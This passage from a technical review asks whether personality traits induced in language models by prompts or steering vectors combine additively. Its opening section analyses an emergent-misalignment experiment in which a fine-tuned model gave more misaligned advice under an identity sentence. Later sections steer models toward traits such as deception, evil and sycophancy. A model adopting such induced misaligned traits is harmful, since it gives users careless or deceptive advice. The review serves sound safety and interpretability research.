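| Fine-tuned, identity sentence | 1,084 of 1,300 | 4.99% | 3.54% |

The identity sentence raised misalignment by 2.91 points in the fine-tuned model and didn't change it in the original, so the interaction contrast, which economists call a difference-in-differences, is 2.91 points. Two more training seeds gave 4.16 and 3.68 points, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual training run.

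However, the identity sentence also cut the fine-tuned model's share of coherent responses from 96.7% to 83.4%. Counting all responses reduced the contrast for the first seed from 2.91 to 1.69 points. Part of that drop comes from a change in weighting, because the 2.91 figure weights every question equally, while pooling the coherent responses gives 2.33. Removing the coherence filter accounts for the rest of the drop, from 2.33 to 1.69, or about a quarter of the pooled contrast.

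The true contrast could be lower than the remaining 1.69 points. If every incoherent response without the identity sentence were misaligned and none with it were, the contrast would be −1.6 points. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 18.3 points. The negative figure is implausible because it requires the sentence to make incoherent responses much safer. The clearest interaction in the experiment is in coherence, which the sentence reduced by 13.3 points in the fine-tuned model and not at all in the original.

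The misalignment result also depends on the questions. The contrast averaged 4.19 points on 18 practical questions written for the project, such as whether to click a link in an urgent email from a bank, but only 0.04 on eight standard questions from earlier research. Dropping the bank question alone lowers the overall contrast from 2.91 to 2.40. The published results for individual questions imply a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the uncorrected contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. The zeros in the original model could reflect a floor effect. The sentence multiplied the fine-tuned model's rate by 2.4, and the same proportional increase in the original model, for example from 0.05% to 0.12%, could easily have been missed in 650 responses per cell.

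The judge, GPT-4o, may also have contributed to the apparent interaction. With the identity sentence, the fine-tuned model tended to drop headings and lists and write in a casual first person. If GPT-4o rates advice as more careless when its tone is casual, it would overstate misalignment mainly in that cell. Human ratings of responses from all four cells would test this.

The experiment also can't show that the effect depends on the model's identity. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* found that removing Qwen's default prompt from harmful training data largely prevented emergent misalignment in a larger Qwen model, which fits an explanation based on identity. But *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found that misalignment was stronger when the test prompt matched the training prompt, so any fixed text might have become a cue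 for misalignment. The researcher proposed testing a different identity ("You are Llama, created by Meta AI") and a nonsense sentence of the same length, but did not run either control.

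## Do traits set by prompts combine additively?

Prompting is the easiest way to induce several traits at once, yet researchers have rarely put two personality traits in one prompt and also measured each alone. *Principled Personas* (2025), for example, tested one attribute per persona and left interactions between attributes for future work. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that cross a trait with a role or a style of speech, or that combine other kinds of prompt content. In these experiments, the joint effect seldom equals the sum of the separate effects and is usually smaller.

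### Two personality traits in one prompt

*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) has the most complete design. It used prompts to set each of an AI partner's Big Five traits independently to high or low, which makes 32 combinations. The paper reports main effects, but researchers could also estimate all ten pairwise interactions from the same data. Those estimates could only compare high with low settings, because the prompts set all five traits for every partner.

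Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, tested nine pairs of traits on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text. The model filled in Big Five questionnaires, answering each item from 1 to 5. Without a personality prompt, it scored 3.38 for extraversion on the shorter questionnaire, and with a prompt for high extraversion it scored 5.00. The published scores allow us to calculate what happened when a second trait joined that prompt:

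| Second trait | Extraversion with second trait alone | Additive prediction for both | Extraversion with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | 1.75 | 3.37 | 4.50 |
| High neuroticism | 1.38 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Low openness | 1.25 | 2.87 | 4.50 |
| Low conscientiousness | 4.13 | 5.75 | 4.50 |

Three of the second traits lowered extraversion by about two points when used alone, but by only half a point when the prompt also asked for extraversion. The scale's upper limit could explain the difference. If the extraversion prompt alone would have scored between 6.1 and 6.6 without that limit, subtracting each trait's separate effect would give 4.50 in all three cases.

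A ceiling can't explain the last row, because low conscientiousness raised extraversion when used alone and lowered it in combination. The explicit request for extraversion seems instead to have overridden most of the spillover from the other trait. The evidence is weak, because the reversal depends on a half-point difference and the scores have no error bars. On the longer questionnaire, extraversion in the same four pairs ranged from 3.67 to 4.50, so the identical scores in the table are partly due to chance.

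The same pattern holds for the other traits. Nine pairs of prompted traits give 18 cases, and in all 18 the trait scored within half a point of its score when prompted alone. The single-trait score therefore predicts a trait named in the prompt better than the additive prediction does. In four of the five pairs without high extraversion, the additive prediction for extraversion was below 1, the lowest possible score.

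Jia and colleagues also tested the model on questions about images, where the interactions are harder to dismiss because some effects reverse direction, and no change of scale can remove a reversal. HallusionBench tests whether models describe things that aren't in the picture. High conscientiousness alone lowered accuracy from 40.6% to 35.6%. High extraversion alone lowered it to 14.1%, but adding high conscientiousness to that prompt raised it to 24.4%. Low openness alone lowered accuracy by 5.7 points but raised it by 7.0 when added to high extraversion. On the Chinese version of another benchmark, MMBench, high conscientiousness alone lowered accuracy by 4.3 points but raised it by 7.0 when added to high extraversion, which had lowered accuracy to 57.2% on its own.

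But the prompts for pairs also differed from the single-trait prompts in that a second language model had merged the two trait descriptions into one text, which may have weakened both. If the extraversion prompt causes most of the accuracy loss, weakening it would recover some accuracy whatever the second trait was. The MMBench results fit this explanation, since all four pairs with high extraversion did better than the additive prediction and all five other pairs did worse. To separate the traits' interaction from the effect of merging, researchers would have to pass the single-trait prompts through the same rewriting step, with a neutral description in place of the missing trait.

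### A trait combined with a role or a style

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger factorial experiment. They crossed six personality conditions (no trait specified, or one of the Big Five set high) with three roles (chat partner, electronics shop salesperson and electronics shop customer) and three styles (unspecified, emotional and rational). GPT-5.2 played the speaker in 20 ten-turn dialogues per language for each of the 54 combinations, giving 2,160 dialogues across English and Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how strongly the speaker expressed each trait, from 1 to 5.

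No cell sets two personality traits, so the experiment can't show whether extraversion and agreeableness interact, for example. It shows whether a trait prompt has the same effect in different settings. The table gives ω², the estimated share of variation in the trait's score that each interaction explains:

| Trait | Trait × role, no style specified | Trait × style, chat role | Trait × role, averaged over styles |
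|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.122 | 0.004 (not significant) | 0.141 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.200 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| Extraversion | 0.000 (not significant) | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| Agreeableness | 0.019 (not significant) | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Neuroticism | 0.009 | 0.072 | 0.042 |

When no style was specified, the effect of prompting for openness or conscientiousness clearly depended on the role. For conscientiousness, the interaction explained more of the variation than either the trait prompt (0.134) or the role (0.171). The salesperson role also made the personality conditions similar to each other, except for neuroticism.

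Nagao and colleagues conclude that the extraversion prompt and the role contributed largely independently, but that holds only when the prompt specifies no style. Averaged over all three styles, the interaction is small but significant. Conscientiousness, by contrast, had a large interaction with role that nearly disappeared when averaged over the styles. Part of that drop occurs because the interaction is measured relative to total variation, which the styles increase a lot. But if we work back from the F statistics and assume similar noise within cells, the interaction itself is also less than half as large. For openness it stays about the same size. An experiment that varied only traits and roles would therefore have given a misleading picture of two of the five traits.

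The neuroticism result clearly shows a ceiling effect. In the chat role, the neuroticism prompt produced the maximum score under all three styles, so style could change the score only when the prompt was absent. When the scores in one row of a two-row table are all the same, the variation in the other row splits equally between the main effect of the column factor, here style, and the interaction. This is why both have an ω² of 0.072.

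These results apply to one wording of each prompt. Nagao and colleagues treated each dialogue as an independent observation, so their tests account for variation between dialogues but not for how much the interactions would change with another list of adjectives. The study also had no human ratings. Scores from a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated strongly with the first judge's on neuroticism (0.90) but only moderately on agreeableness (0.50).

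Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found a stronger interaction by combining a personality sentence with classic psychology experiments. One experiment tests framing, the tendency to prefer a sure option more when the choices are described as gains than when they are described as losses. The score is the rate of choosing the sure option under the gain description minus the rate under the loss description. With no personality sentence, telling gpt-oss-120B that it was in a framing experiment raised the score from 0.02 to 0.62. With a sentence telling the model it was "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others", the same information lowered the score from 0.04 to −0.32. The interaction contrast is about −0.96, and the reversal also appeared in a second, invented scenario. Since the sentence mentions being comfortable disagreeing, the model may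 have treated it as an instruction to defy the expected result.

In another of Bose's experiments, a scripted peer either did or didn't do the model a favor before asking for something costly. The model agreed every time when its prompt included a sentence for high agreeableness, and almost never when the sentence was for low agreeableness, whether or not it had received the favor. Because these rates are at or near 100% and 0%, the experiment can't detect an interaction between the favor and the personality.

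### Two identity cues in one conversation

A prompt can also influence a model through hints. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how a user's passing references, such as slang or a holiday, change the films a model recommends. They tested five models with 50 matched dialogues per condition. The cues hint at the user's identity rather than giving the model a trait, but the design has a control that most trait experiments lack. Each dialogue that combined two identities had four user turns, two hinting at each identity. In the matching single-identity dialogues, neutral filler replaced the two cues for the other identity, which kept the dialogue length and the number of cues for the remaining identity the same.

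Their interaction contrast, ψ, compares two differences. For Llama 3 8B, these are the changes from the neutral dialogue, in percentage points, in the share of recommended films that a judge associated with any race:

| | Female cues | Male cues |
|---|---|---|
| Black cues | +21.6 | +0.4 |
| White cues | −4.8 | −9.2 |
| Difference | 26.4 | 9.6 |

Here ψ is 26.4 − 9.6 = 16.8 points, so the difference between Black and White cues was larger when the other cues suggested a woman. Yan and colleagues calculated 405 such contrasts, and 12 were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Five were in Llama, six in Qwen3-14B, one in Phi-4 and none in the other two models. They applied the correction separately within 45 groups of tests. If there were no interactions, about two groups would contain a false positive, but seven contained a significant result. So some of the interactions are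 probably real, but they don't follow a common pattern across models.

Yan and colleagues also calculated the usual interaction contrast, with the neutral dialogue as the baseline. None of 90 contrasts was significant for the first identity in each pair, and three of 90 were for the second. They consider this compatible with the significant values of ψ. But ψ is a sum and difference of four of these contrasts, so it would be zero if all four were zero. The more likely explanation is low power. The published effect size for the 16.8-point result implies a standard error of about 6 points. Four contrasts of about 4 points each could combine to produce that result, and a test with a similar standard error would usually fail to detect any of them.

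Yan and colleagues base their main claim, that behavior is sub-additive, on another measure. For three of the models, they embedded the plot summaries of the recommended films and calculated the distance between the cued and neutral lists as one minus their cosine similarity. With both cues, this distance was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two single-cue distances.

As explained earlier, a distance can't show whether signed effects add. This distance also behaves like a squared length, so two shifts at right angles add exactly and two in the same direction look super-additive. Right angles therefore can't explain the shortfall. Background variation can explain it, because almost any change to a conversation may swap a few films. If the cues had no effect, each distance would contain only this background, and the joint distance would be 50% below the sum of the single-cue distances.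 Additive shifts at right angles would produce the observed shortfall if background made up 56% to 76% of the average single-cue distance. That is plausible, since cues suggesting a White user caused no significant shift in any of the five models.

A list of five films also has less room for films associated with gender when it includes more films associated with race. In Llama, the shares of the two kinds of film tended to move in opposite directions in five of the six combinations of race and gender.

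The cues combined more additively in the models' activations than in their behavior. Yan and colleagues fitted the change in activations caused by both cues as a weighted sum of the changes caused by each. Exact addition would give both weights a value of 1. For race and gender in Llama, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs, the weighted sum left 30% to 42% of the length of the joint change unexplained, so the addition is only approximate. The weights may understate how additive the changes are, because all three changes are measured from the same neutral dialogue, and any peculiarity of that dialogue pulls the weights below 1. The apparent contrast between additive activations and sub-additive behavior could therefore come largely from how each was measured.

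### Repeating the same instruction

Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested the effect of repeating an instruction within a prompt. The instruction told seven models to answer medical questions in eight steps, such as listing the facts and naming the best alternative diagnosis. It could be present or absent in each of three places (the system message, before the question, and after the question), which makes a two-by-two-by-two factorial. With 300 questions, the experiment required 16,800 responses.

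| Copies of the instruction | Responses that passed all eight checks |
|---|---|
| System message only | 88.8% |
| Before the question only | 92.6% |
| After the question only | 89.3% |
| System message and before | 91.5% |
| System message and after | 94.5% |
| Before and after | 93.5% |
| All three | 93.2% |

Lavrenko reports strongly negative departures from additivity, which were inevitable because scores cannot exceed 100%. The analysis sets the score without any instruction to zero, because nothing prompts the model to follow the eight steps. The additive prediction for copies in the system message and before the question is then 88.8 + 92.6 = 181.4%. One copy already brings the score close to 100%, so a second can only reduce the remaining failures. On average, it reduced them from 9.8% to 6.8% of responses.

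Two different traits would also look sub-additive near a ceiling, because the outcome has little room left to rise. The share of responses that committed to an answer too early had more room to change, and it rose by about 0.8 points with each extra copy of the prompt, from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. Whether repeated prompts seem to saturate therefore depends on the outcome, even within one experiment.

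### One attribute among many

Measuring effects in log odds avoids the ceiling. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 57 persona attributes, including demographics, values and health, in models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, and an attribute's effect was the shift in the log odds of one answer over the other when only that attribute changed, for example from low to high risk tolerance.

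These one-at-a-time effects are fairly predictable within a model. Zhou and colleagues compared seven models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Multiplying every effect in the raw model by a single number accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared effects after training. Separate multipliers for each attribute and type of task improved predictions on 45 new questions in six of the seven models, but by at most 3.1 percentage points. The improvement was clearly above chance in only two models.

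When Zhou and colleagues reused one model's separate multipliers for another model, adjusting only their overall strength, the multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. When they reworded the prompt, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted significantly better than the old ones in all six models tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old multipliers still predicted better than a single multiplier in four of the six models.

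If the joint prompt words the traits differently or is tested on a different model, an additive prediction from published single-trait effects can fail even though the traits don't interact. All four cells of a 2×2 design therefore need the same model and the same wording of each trait.

Zhou and colleagues inserted one trait statement into a full profile of an invented person, or replaced one field of the profile. In the raw models, the trait's effect was then only 2% to 10% as large as when the statement stood alone. If effects added in log odds, it would have stayed the same size. The shrinkage is too large for a bounded scale to explain, but it may have little to do with the content of the other attributes. A single line may get less weight in a long prompt, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the profile's content from that of its length or the line's position. The remaining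 effects were also small enough for rounding in the models' arithmetic to matter.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found a similar loss inside models. When they added education, decision style and background to personas defined only by age and gender, the average distance between the personas' activations in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 14.4 to 5.9. If each attribute had contributed its own shift, the distance would have grown. They report that the activations changed little when they varied the length of the prompt, and they attribute the loss to interference between attributes. The loss was also much smaller for some combinations of attributes than for others, which again suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

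Shrinkage also appears in behavior. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), demographic details about a user shifted the model's empathy less when the description combined several than when it gave only one.

### Predicting the effect of a joint prompt

The size of a typical interaction between two prompted traits is unknown, because no experiment has yet tested pairs of personality prompts while also using neutral text in place of any absent trait, wording each trait several ways, and keeping scores away from the limits of the scale. Existing results give some guidance, which depends on whether the prompt directly asks for the outcome being measured.

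When a prompt explicitly asks for the trait being scored, such as extraversion, the score from that trait's own prompt is the best starting point for predicting the score when traits are combined. A second trait seems to affect the score much less when the prompt includes such an explicit instruction. This rule rests mainly on one model's questionnaire answers. It probably fails for long persona descriptions, in which each attribute loses most of its effect.

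Single-trait results are a poor guide to how a joint prompt will affect outcomes it doesn't mention. For both accuracy on image questions and susceptibility to framing, some additions to the prompt had opposite effects depending on what else it contained. Output format had a similarly inconsistent effect on code in the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues. Auditors often most want to predict side effects of this kind, such as lost accuracy or added sycophancy. For these, they need to test the joint prompt itself.

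## Do traits set by steering vectors combine additively?

The behavioral effects of two steering vectors don't reliably add, even though researchers can add the vectors themselves without rewording any instruction or making a prompt longer. When vectors are combined at strengths that work well for each trait alone, one or both traits usually become weaker. Most studies haven't measured all the cells needed to tell how much of this loss is interaction and how much is spillover.

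### Why the effects need not add

Let F(h) be the expected trait score when the activations at some layer are h, and let a and b be two steering vectors multiplied by their coefficients. The interaction contrast is:

F(h + a + b) − F(h + a) − F(h + b) + F(h)

The contrast would be zero for any two vectors if everything after that layer, including the scoring, were linear. In a real model, it is roughly aᵀHb for small pushes, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. This can be large even when the vectors are orthogonal (aᵀb = 0). For example, suppose a score is the product of two features, x and y, which are both zero at baseline. If one vector raises only x to 1 and an orthogonal vector raises only y to 1, neither changes the score alone, but together they raise it to 1.

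The later layers of a language model are highly nonlinear. For example, many models rescale the activations before each processing step, so adding a second steering vector reduces the first one's share of the total.

Vectors extracted separately also differ in length and may overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared vectors in Llama 3.2 3B. The longest personality vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Cosine similarity between tone-of-voice vectors ranged from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic). They argue that long vectors dominate a sum and that opposed vectors cancel.

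Neither effect is an interaction in itself. Suppose two vectors are each 10 units long and have a cosine similarity of −0.45. Adding the second reduces the push along the first from 10 units to 5.5. The second vector alone pushes 4.5 units in the opposite direction, so the additive prediction already includes this loss.

Large or overlapping steering vectors can cause an interaction indirectly, because together they may push the activations into a range where the trait score levels off or the text becomes incoherent.

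### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test. They steered Qwen3-8B toward every pair of their 19 general traits, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest they used. Layer 20 had most often worked best for single traits. They compared each trait's score, from 0 to 100, with its maximum score under single-trait steering and labeled the pairs as follows:

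- **Constructive:** both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points.
- **Dominant:** one trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 points.
- **Destructive:** both traits fall by more than 20 points.

The results depended on whether the model expressed the traits by default, meaning that they scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points from steering.

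| Traits expressed by default | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Neither | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | 86.2 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that default traits act as anchors that keep a combination from collapsing. But only three of the 19 traits were defaults, so the first two rows are based on those three. The labels also make this result likely, because a default trait gains little from steering and so usually has to end up well below its baseline to fall by more than 20 points. A trait that steering raises from 10 to 80 only has to lose 30% of its gain, which is 21 points.

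The rules also overlap and leave gaps. Two traits that each fall from 90 to 60 fit the definitions of both "dominant" and "destructive", while two that each fall from 60 to 45 fit none of the three definitions.

A more serious problem is that the labels compare the joint score only with the single-trait score. Suppose researchers steer a model toward humor and somberness and score both traits in all four cells:

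| Cell | Humor score | Somberness score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 35 | 30 |
| Humor vector only | 75 | 5 |
| Somberness vector only | 5 | 70 |
| Both vectors | 45 | 45 |

When the two vectors are combined, humor falls from 75 to 45 and somberness from 70 to 45, so the pair counts as destructive. But the additive predictions are 75 + 5 − 35 = 45 for humor and 70 + 5 − 30 = 45 for somberness, so there is no interaction. Each vector suppresses the other trait, which is ordinary spillover. The labels are not based on the baseline scores or on the score of 5 that each trait gets under the other vector alone. To calculate the interaction contrasts, researchers need all eight scores, four for each trait.

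An interaction can also be easy to miss in a constructive pair. Suppose charisma scores 20 at baseline, 60 with its own vector, 45 with an extraversion vector and 60 with both. Adding the extraversion vector to the charisma vector doesn't lower the score, but the joint score is 25 points below the additive prediction of 85.

The destructive label is more informative when a trait's baseline is low. Scores can't go below zero, so spillover can lower a trait by at most its baseline score. If "evil" scores 5 without steering and the second vector reduces its steered score by more than 20 points, more than 15 points of that fall must come from interaction. The destructive pairs that Zeng and colleagues name include evil with sarcastic, angry with evil, and evil with sycophantic. An ordinary assistant probably shows little evil or anger, so many of the 40 pairs are probably sub-additive. This assumes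 the single-trait scores came from the same layer and coefficient as the joint scores. If they were the best of several settings, part of each fall would not be due to the second vector.

Traits in destructive pairs probably collapsed because the combined push was too large. The two vectors in these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant pairs, and adding vectors that point in more similar directions produces a longer push. If the vectors had canceled instead, destructive pairs should have had the lowest similarity. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test random vectors of equal size, the control described earlier. Repeating the pairs at half strength would also help test this explanation. They have only one result per pair, so it is unknown how many pairs would be labeled differently in a repeat.

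### Conflicting findings

Other studies disagree about how well vectors combine. *PERSONA* reports that vectors for the Big Five are nearly orthogonal and add predictably. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that addition works reliably once researchers tune the layer and strength for each attribute. Bhandari and colleagues made their vectors orthogonal and found that steering one trait still changed others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* finds that vectors for writing preferences combine poorly.

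| Study | Vectors | Layers and strengths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | Outgoing and compassionate, together | Same layer (18 to 22); outgoing at 1, compassionate from −1 to 2 | Compassionate vector changed extraversion by at most 1.2 points out of 100 |
| Kang and colleagues | Output language and conciseness, together, in four models | A separate layer and tuned strength for each | Generally worse than prompting for both |
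| Bhandari and colleagues | Big Five, one at a time, in two models | Positive compared with negative steering | Largest side effect about the same size as the intended effect |
| *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* | Pairs from 36 writing preferences, in two models | Layer 16 or 20; five methods of combining | Trait scores 16 to 40 points below single-trait steering |

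### Do Big Five vectors interfere with each other?

The dispute over Big Five vectors is mostly about spillover, because Bhandari and colleagues never steered two traits together. Their main comparison uses only the largest of the four side effects for each trait. They also compared opposite directions of steering, which makes every effect look larger than a comparison with an unsteered model would. The controlled experiment in *PERSONA* covered one pair of traits, which may have unusually little spillover.

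*PERSONA* kept the outgoing vector on while raising the compassionate coefficient from −1 to 2, and extraversion at layer 20 rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The paper treats this result as evidence that the traits are causally independent, but we can't calculate the interaction contrast for extraversion without the matching extraversion scores when the outgoing vector is off.

We can estimate the contrast for agreeableness by borrowing scores from a separate experiment in the same paper, which used the compassionate vector alone:

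| Compassionate coefficient | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, outgoing off | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Agreeableness, outgoing at 1 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Interaction contrast | +13.3 | | +0.1 | +1.1 |

For positive coefficients, the effects look additive, but agreeableness starts at 91 and has little room to rise. Reversing the compassionate vector lowers agreeableness by 19.0 points when used alone, but by 5.7 points when the outgoing vector is also on.

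The ceiling could explain this interaction too. The outgoing vector may make the model more agreeable, but the increase would barely show until something else lowers the score. The estimate is rough because it combines two experiments. However, extraversion with only the outgoing vector was 85.0 in both, and the 13-point gap is much larger than the joint experiment's margins of error, which are about one point.

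### Strength, layer, traits and outcome

Differences in strength explain much of the disagreement. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tuned each vector for the highest trait score that kept average coherence at 75 or above. Two vectors that are each close to that limit will probably exceed it together. The study tried five ways of combining them, with these results on the 0–100 scales:

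| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: trait change | Qwen2.5 7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: trait change | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalize, then add at full strength | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers at full strength | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
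| Average vectors of equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The trait change is again measured from the single-trait score, so it isn't an interaction contrast. Averaging two tuned vectors also halves the strength of each, so trait scores should fall even if the effects add. In the equal-length method, the researchers fixed the overall strength so that each of two vectors had a coefficient of roughly 1, although the tuning had searched coefficients from 1 to 5. With four vectors, each coefficient was only about 0.5. Trait scores fell and coherence rose as they added more vectors, as we would expect from dilution alone. To test for an interaction, they would need to steer each trait alone at the same reduced strength.

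The full-strength methods avoid this problem, but they produced the least coherent text. This suggests that the traits weakened because the combined steering was too strong, and it doesn't show that particular preferences conflict.

The effect of using separate layers is hard to isolate. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kang and colleagues added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14, because those were the layers where each worked best on its own. Using separate layers avoids making one large change to the activations at a single layer, but the second vector then acts on activations that the first has already changed. For the writing preferences, using different layers gave less coherent text than averaging the vectors, but it also used stronger vectors.

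The results also depend on which traits are chosen. A response can easily be both short and in German, but hardly both humorous and somber. The 19 traits in the 171-pair study include near-opposites and near-synonyms. Some of the writing preferences, such as rhyme and screenplay format, were hard to produce even with a single vector.

Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Kang and colleagues combined three measures into one score: the share of responses in the target language, the reduction in length, and relevance to the question. The combined score shows how well a response meets all the goals at once, but testing for an interaction requires a separate value for each measure in all four cells. They also counted length in tokens, so a language that needs more tokens for the same content looks less concise. In one of their examples of success, an answer about vaccines and herd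 immunity was reduced to a single line of broken German.

Scores can depend on how many traits are tested at once. Ghasemi and colleagues tested every combination of one, two and three tones from a set of five. Unsteered responses from Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.80 out of 10 with one target tone, 5.06 with two and 5.22 with three. Every tone appears equally often among the single tones, pairs and triples, so these averages should have been about the same. The judge may score a tone differently when it rates several at once. If so, researchers can't calculate a contrast by combining scores from the one-tone and two-tone tests.

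### Orthogonalization

Removing the overlap between steering vectors reduces spillover in behavior less than the geometry suggests. Bhandari and colleagues found that full orthogonalization in Llama 3 8B lowered the largest side effects, averaged over the Big Five, only from 3.08 to 2.86 points on a five-point scale. In Ministral 8B, they fell from 2.62 to 2.24. The intended effects hardly changed.

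Orthogonalization seems less likely to remove an interaction, because an interaction depends on curvature in the later layers. Orthogonalizing the writing-preference vectors did not prevent large losses in trait expression. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to combine well, because the vectors for language and conciseness overlapped slightly in later layers and were harder to combine. But in the 171-pair study, the dominant pairs, in each of which one trait lost more than 20 points, were the closest to orthogonal on average.

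### Rotation

Ghasemi and colleagues replaced addition with a rotation. Their method has four steps:

1. Find two directions for each trait: its steering vector and the main way in which examples of the trait vary around it.
2. Combine the directions for all the traits into one small subspace.
3. For each token, check which traits the activations point away from, and choose a target direction that favors those traits.
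4. Turn the part of the activations inside the subspace toward the target without changing its length, and leave the rest alone.

They can also add a small push afterwards to strengthen traits that start out weak. They tested the method on five traits: deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy. These are the average gains per trait over no steering, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Model | Method | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
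|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Addition | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| | Rotation | 2.56 | 2.27 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Addition | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Rotation | 2.19 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Addition | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| | Rotation | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.97 |

Rotation is clearly better than vector addition at producing several traits at once, but this doesn't show that the traits' effects add. For vector addition, the researchers chose a new strength for each combination, the largest that kept the text coherent, so the single-trait and joint cells had different doses. They also applied rotation at every layer but vector addition at only a few, which may account for part of rotation's advantage.

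Keeping the length fixed can't be the whole explanation either, because rotation without the extra push had limited effects when a trait started out weak.

Adding a vector shifts every token's activation by the same amount. Rotation leaves a token's activation unchanged if it already points toward every target trait, and otherwise uses a direction that depends on all the traits that need correcting. Even if the later layers were linear, the change to the activations from steering two traits together would generally not equal the sum of the changes from steering each alone. An interaction contrast in a factorial experiment would therefore reflect the rotation method as well as the traits.

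### Sequential re-extraction

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate activations from text that is high and low in a trait, and used the classifier's weights as the steering vector. Normally they would train each classifier on an unsteered model. But if another trait's vector has been added at an earlier layer, the activations shift, and the new vector may no longer point in a useful direction. They therefore trained each later vector on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations steered by the earlier vectors at random strengths.

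They tested the method on Llama 3 8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and a large increase suggests the text is less fluent.

| | Extraversion (1–5) | Neuroticism (1–5) | Agreeableness (1–5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
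| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

If the later layers were linear, a vector would have the same effect however much the activations had already shifted. If Hoppe and colleagues are right about why separately trained vectors fail, inducing one trait changes the effect of the vector for another, which is an interaction. However, retraining also reduced the overlap between the vectors, and that may have contributed. Testing vectors that had been orthogonalized but not retrained would distinguish between the two explanations.

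The improvement doesn't show that the retrained vectors have additive effects. Testing for additivity requires each trait's score when it is steered alone at the same strength. These single-trait cells must also use the retrained vectors. Otherwise, the comparison changes a trait's vector at the same time as it adds the other trait.

### Does a combination have its own direction?

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector directly for each of 12 pairs of traits. They scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on eight traits from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking and extraverted intuition. For each pair, they had a model answer questions as the ten characters with the highest combined score and as the ten with the lowest, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations.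 They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors closest to this joint vector.

On average, the best weighted sum of the pair's two single-trait vectors left 38% of the joint vector's length unexplained in Llama 3.1 8B, 35% in Qwen3 8B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. Sums of single-trait vectors unrelated to the pair left 77%, 77% and 38%. The pair's own vectors therefore account for much of the joint vector, but not all. The figures for Llama and Qwen are similar to the 30% to 42% that Yan and colleagues found for identity cues in prompts.

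The unexplained part could be specific to the combination or could be noise, because each vector came from only 20 characters. Extracting the same single-trait vector from a different set of characters would show how much vectors vary by chance. The two traits also had unequal weights in many pairs. For introverted thinking and extraverted intuition in Llama, the weights were 0.93 and 0.25, so adding the vectors at equal strength would produce a noticeably different direction.

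In Llama, steering with the joint vector for this pair changed both trait scores together. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether the weighted sum of single-trait vectors has the same effect on behavior. Steering with the joint vector and with the weighted sum, both scaled to the same length, would show whether the part of the joint vector that the sum doesn't explain affects behavior.

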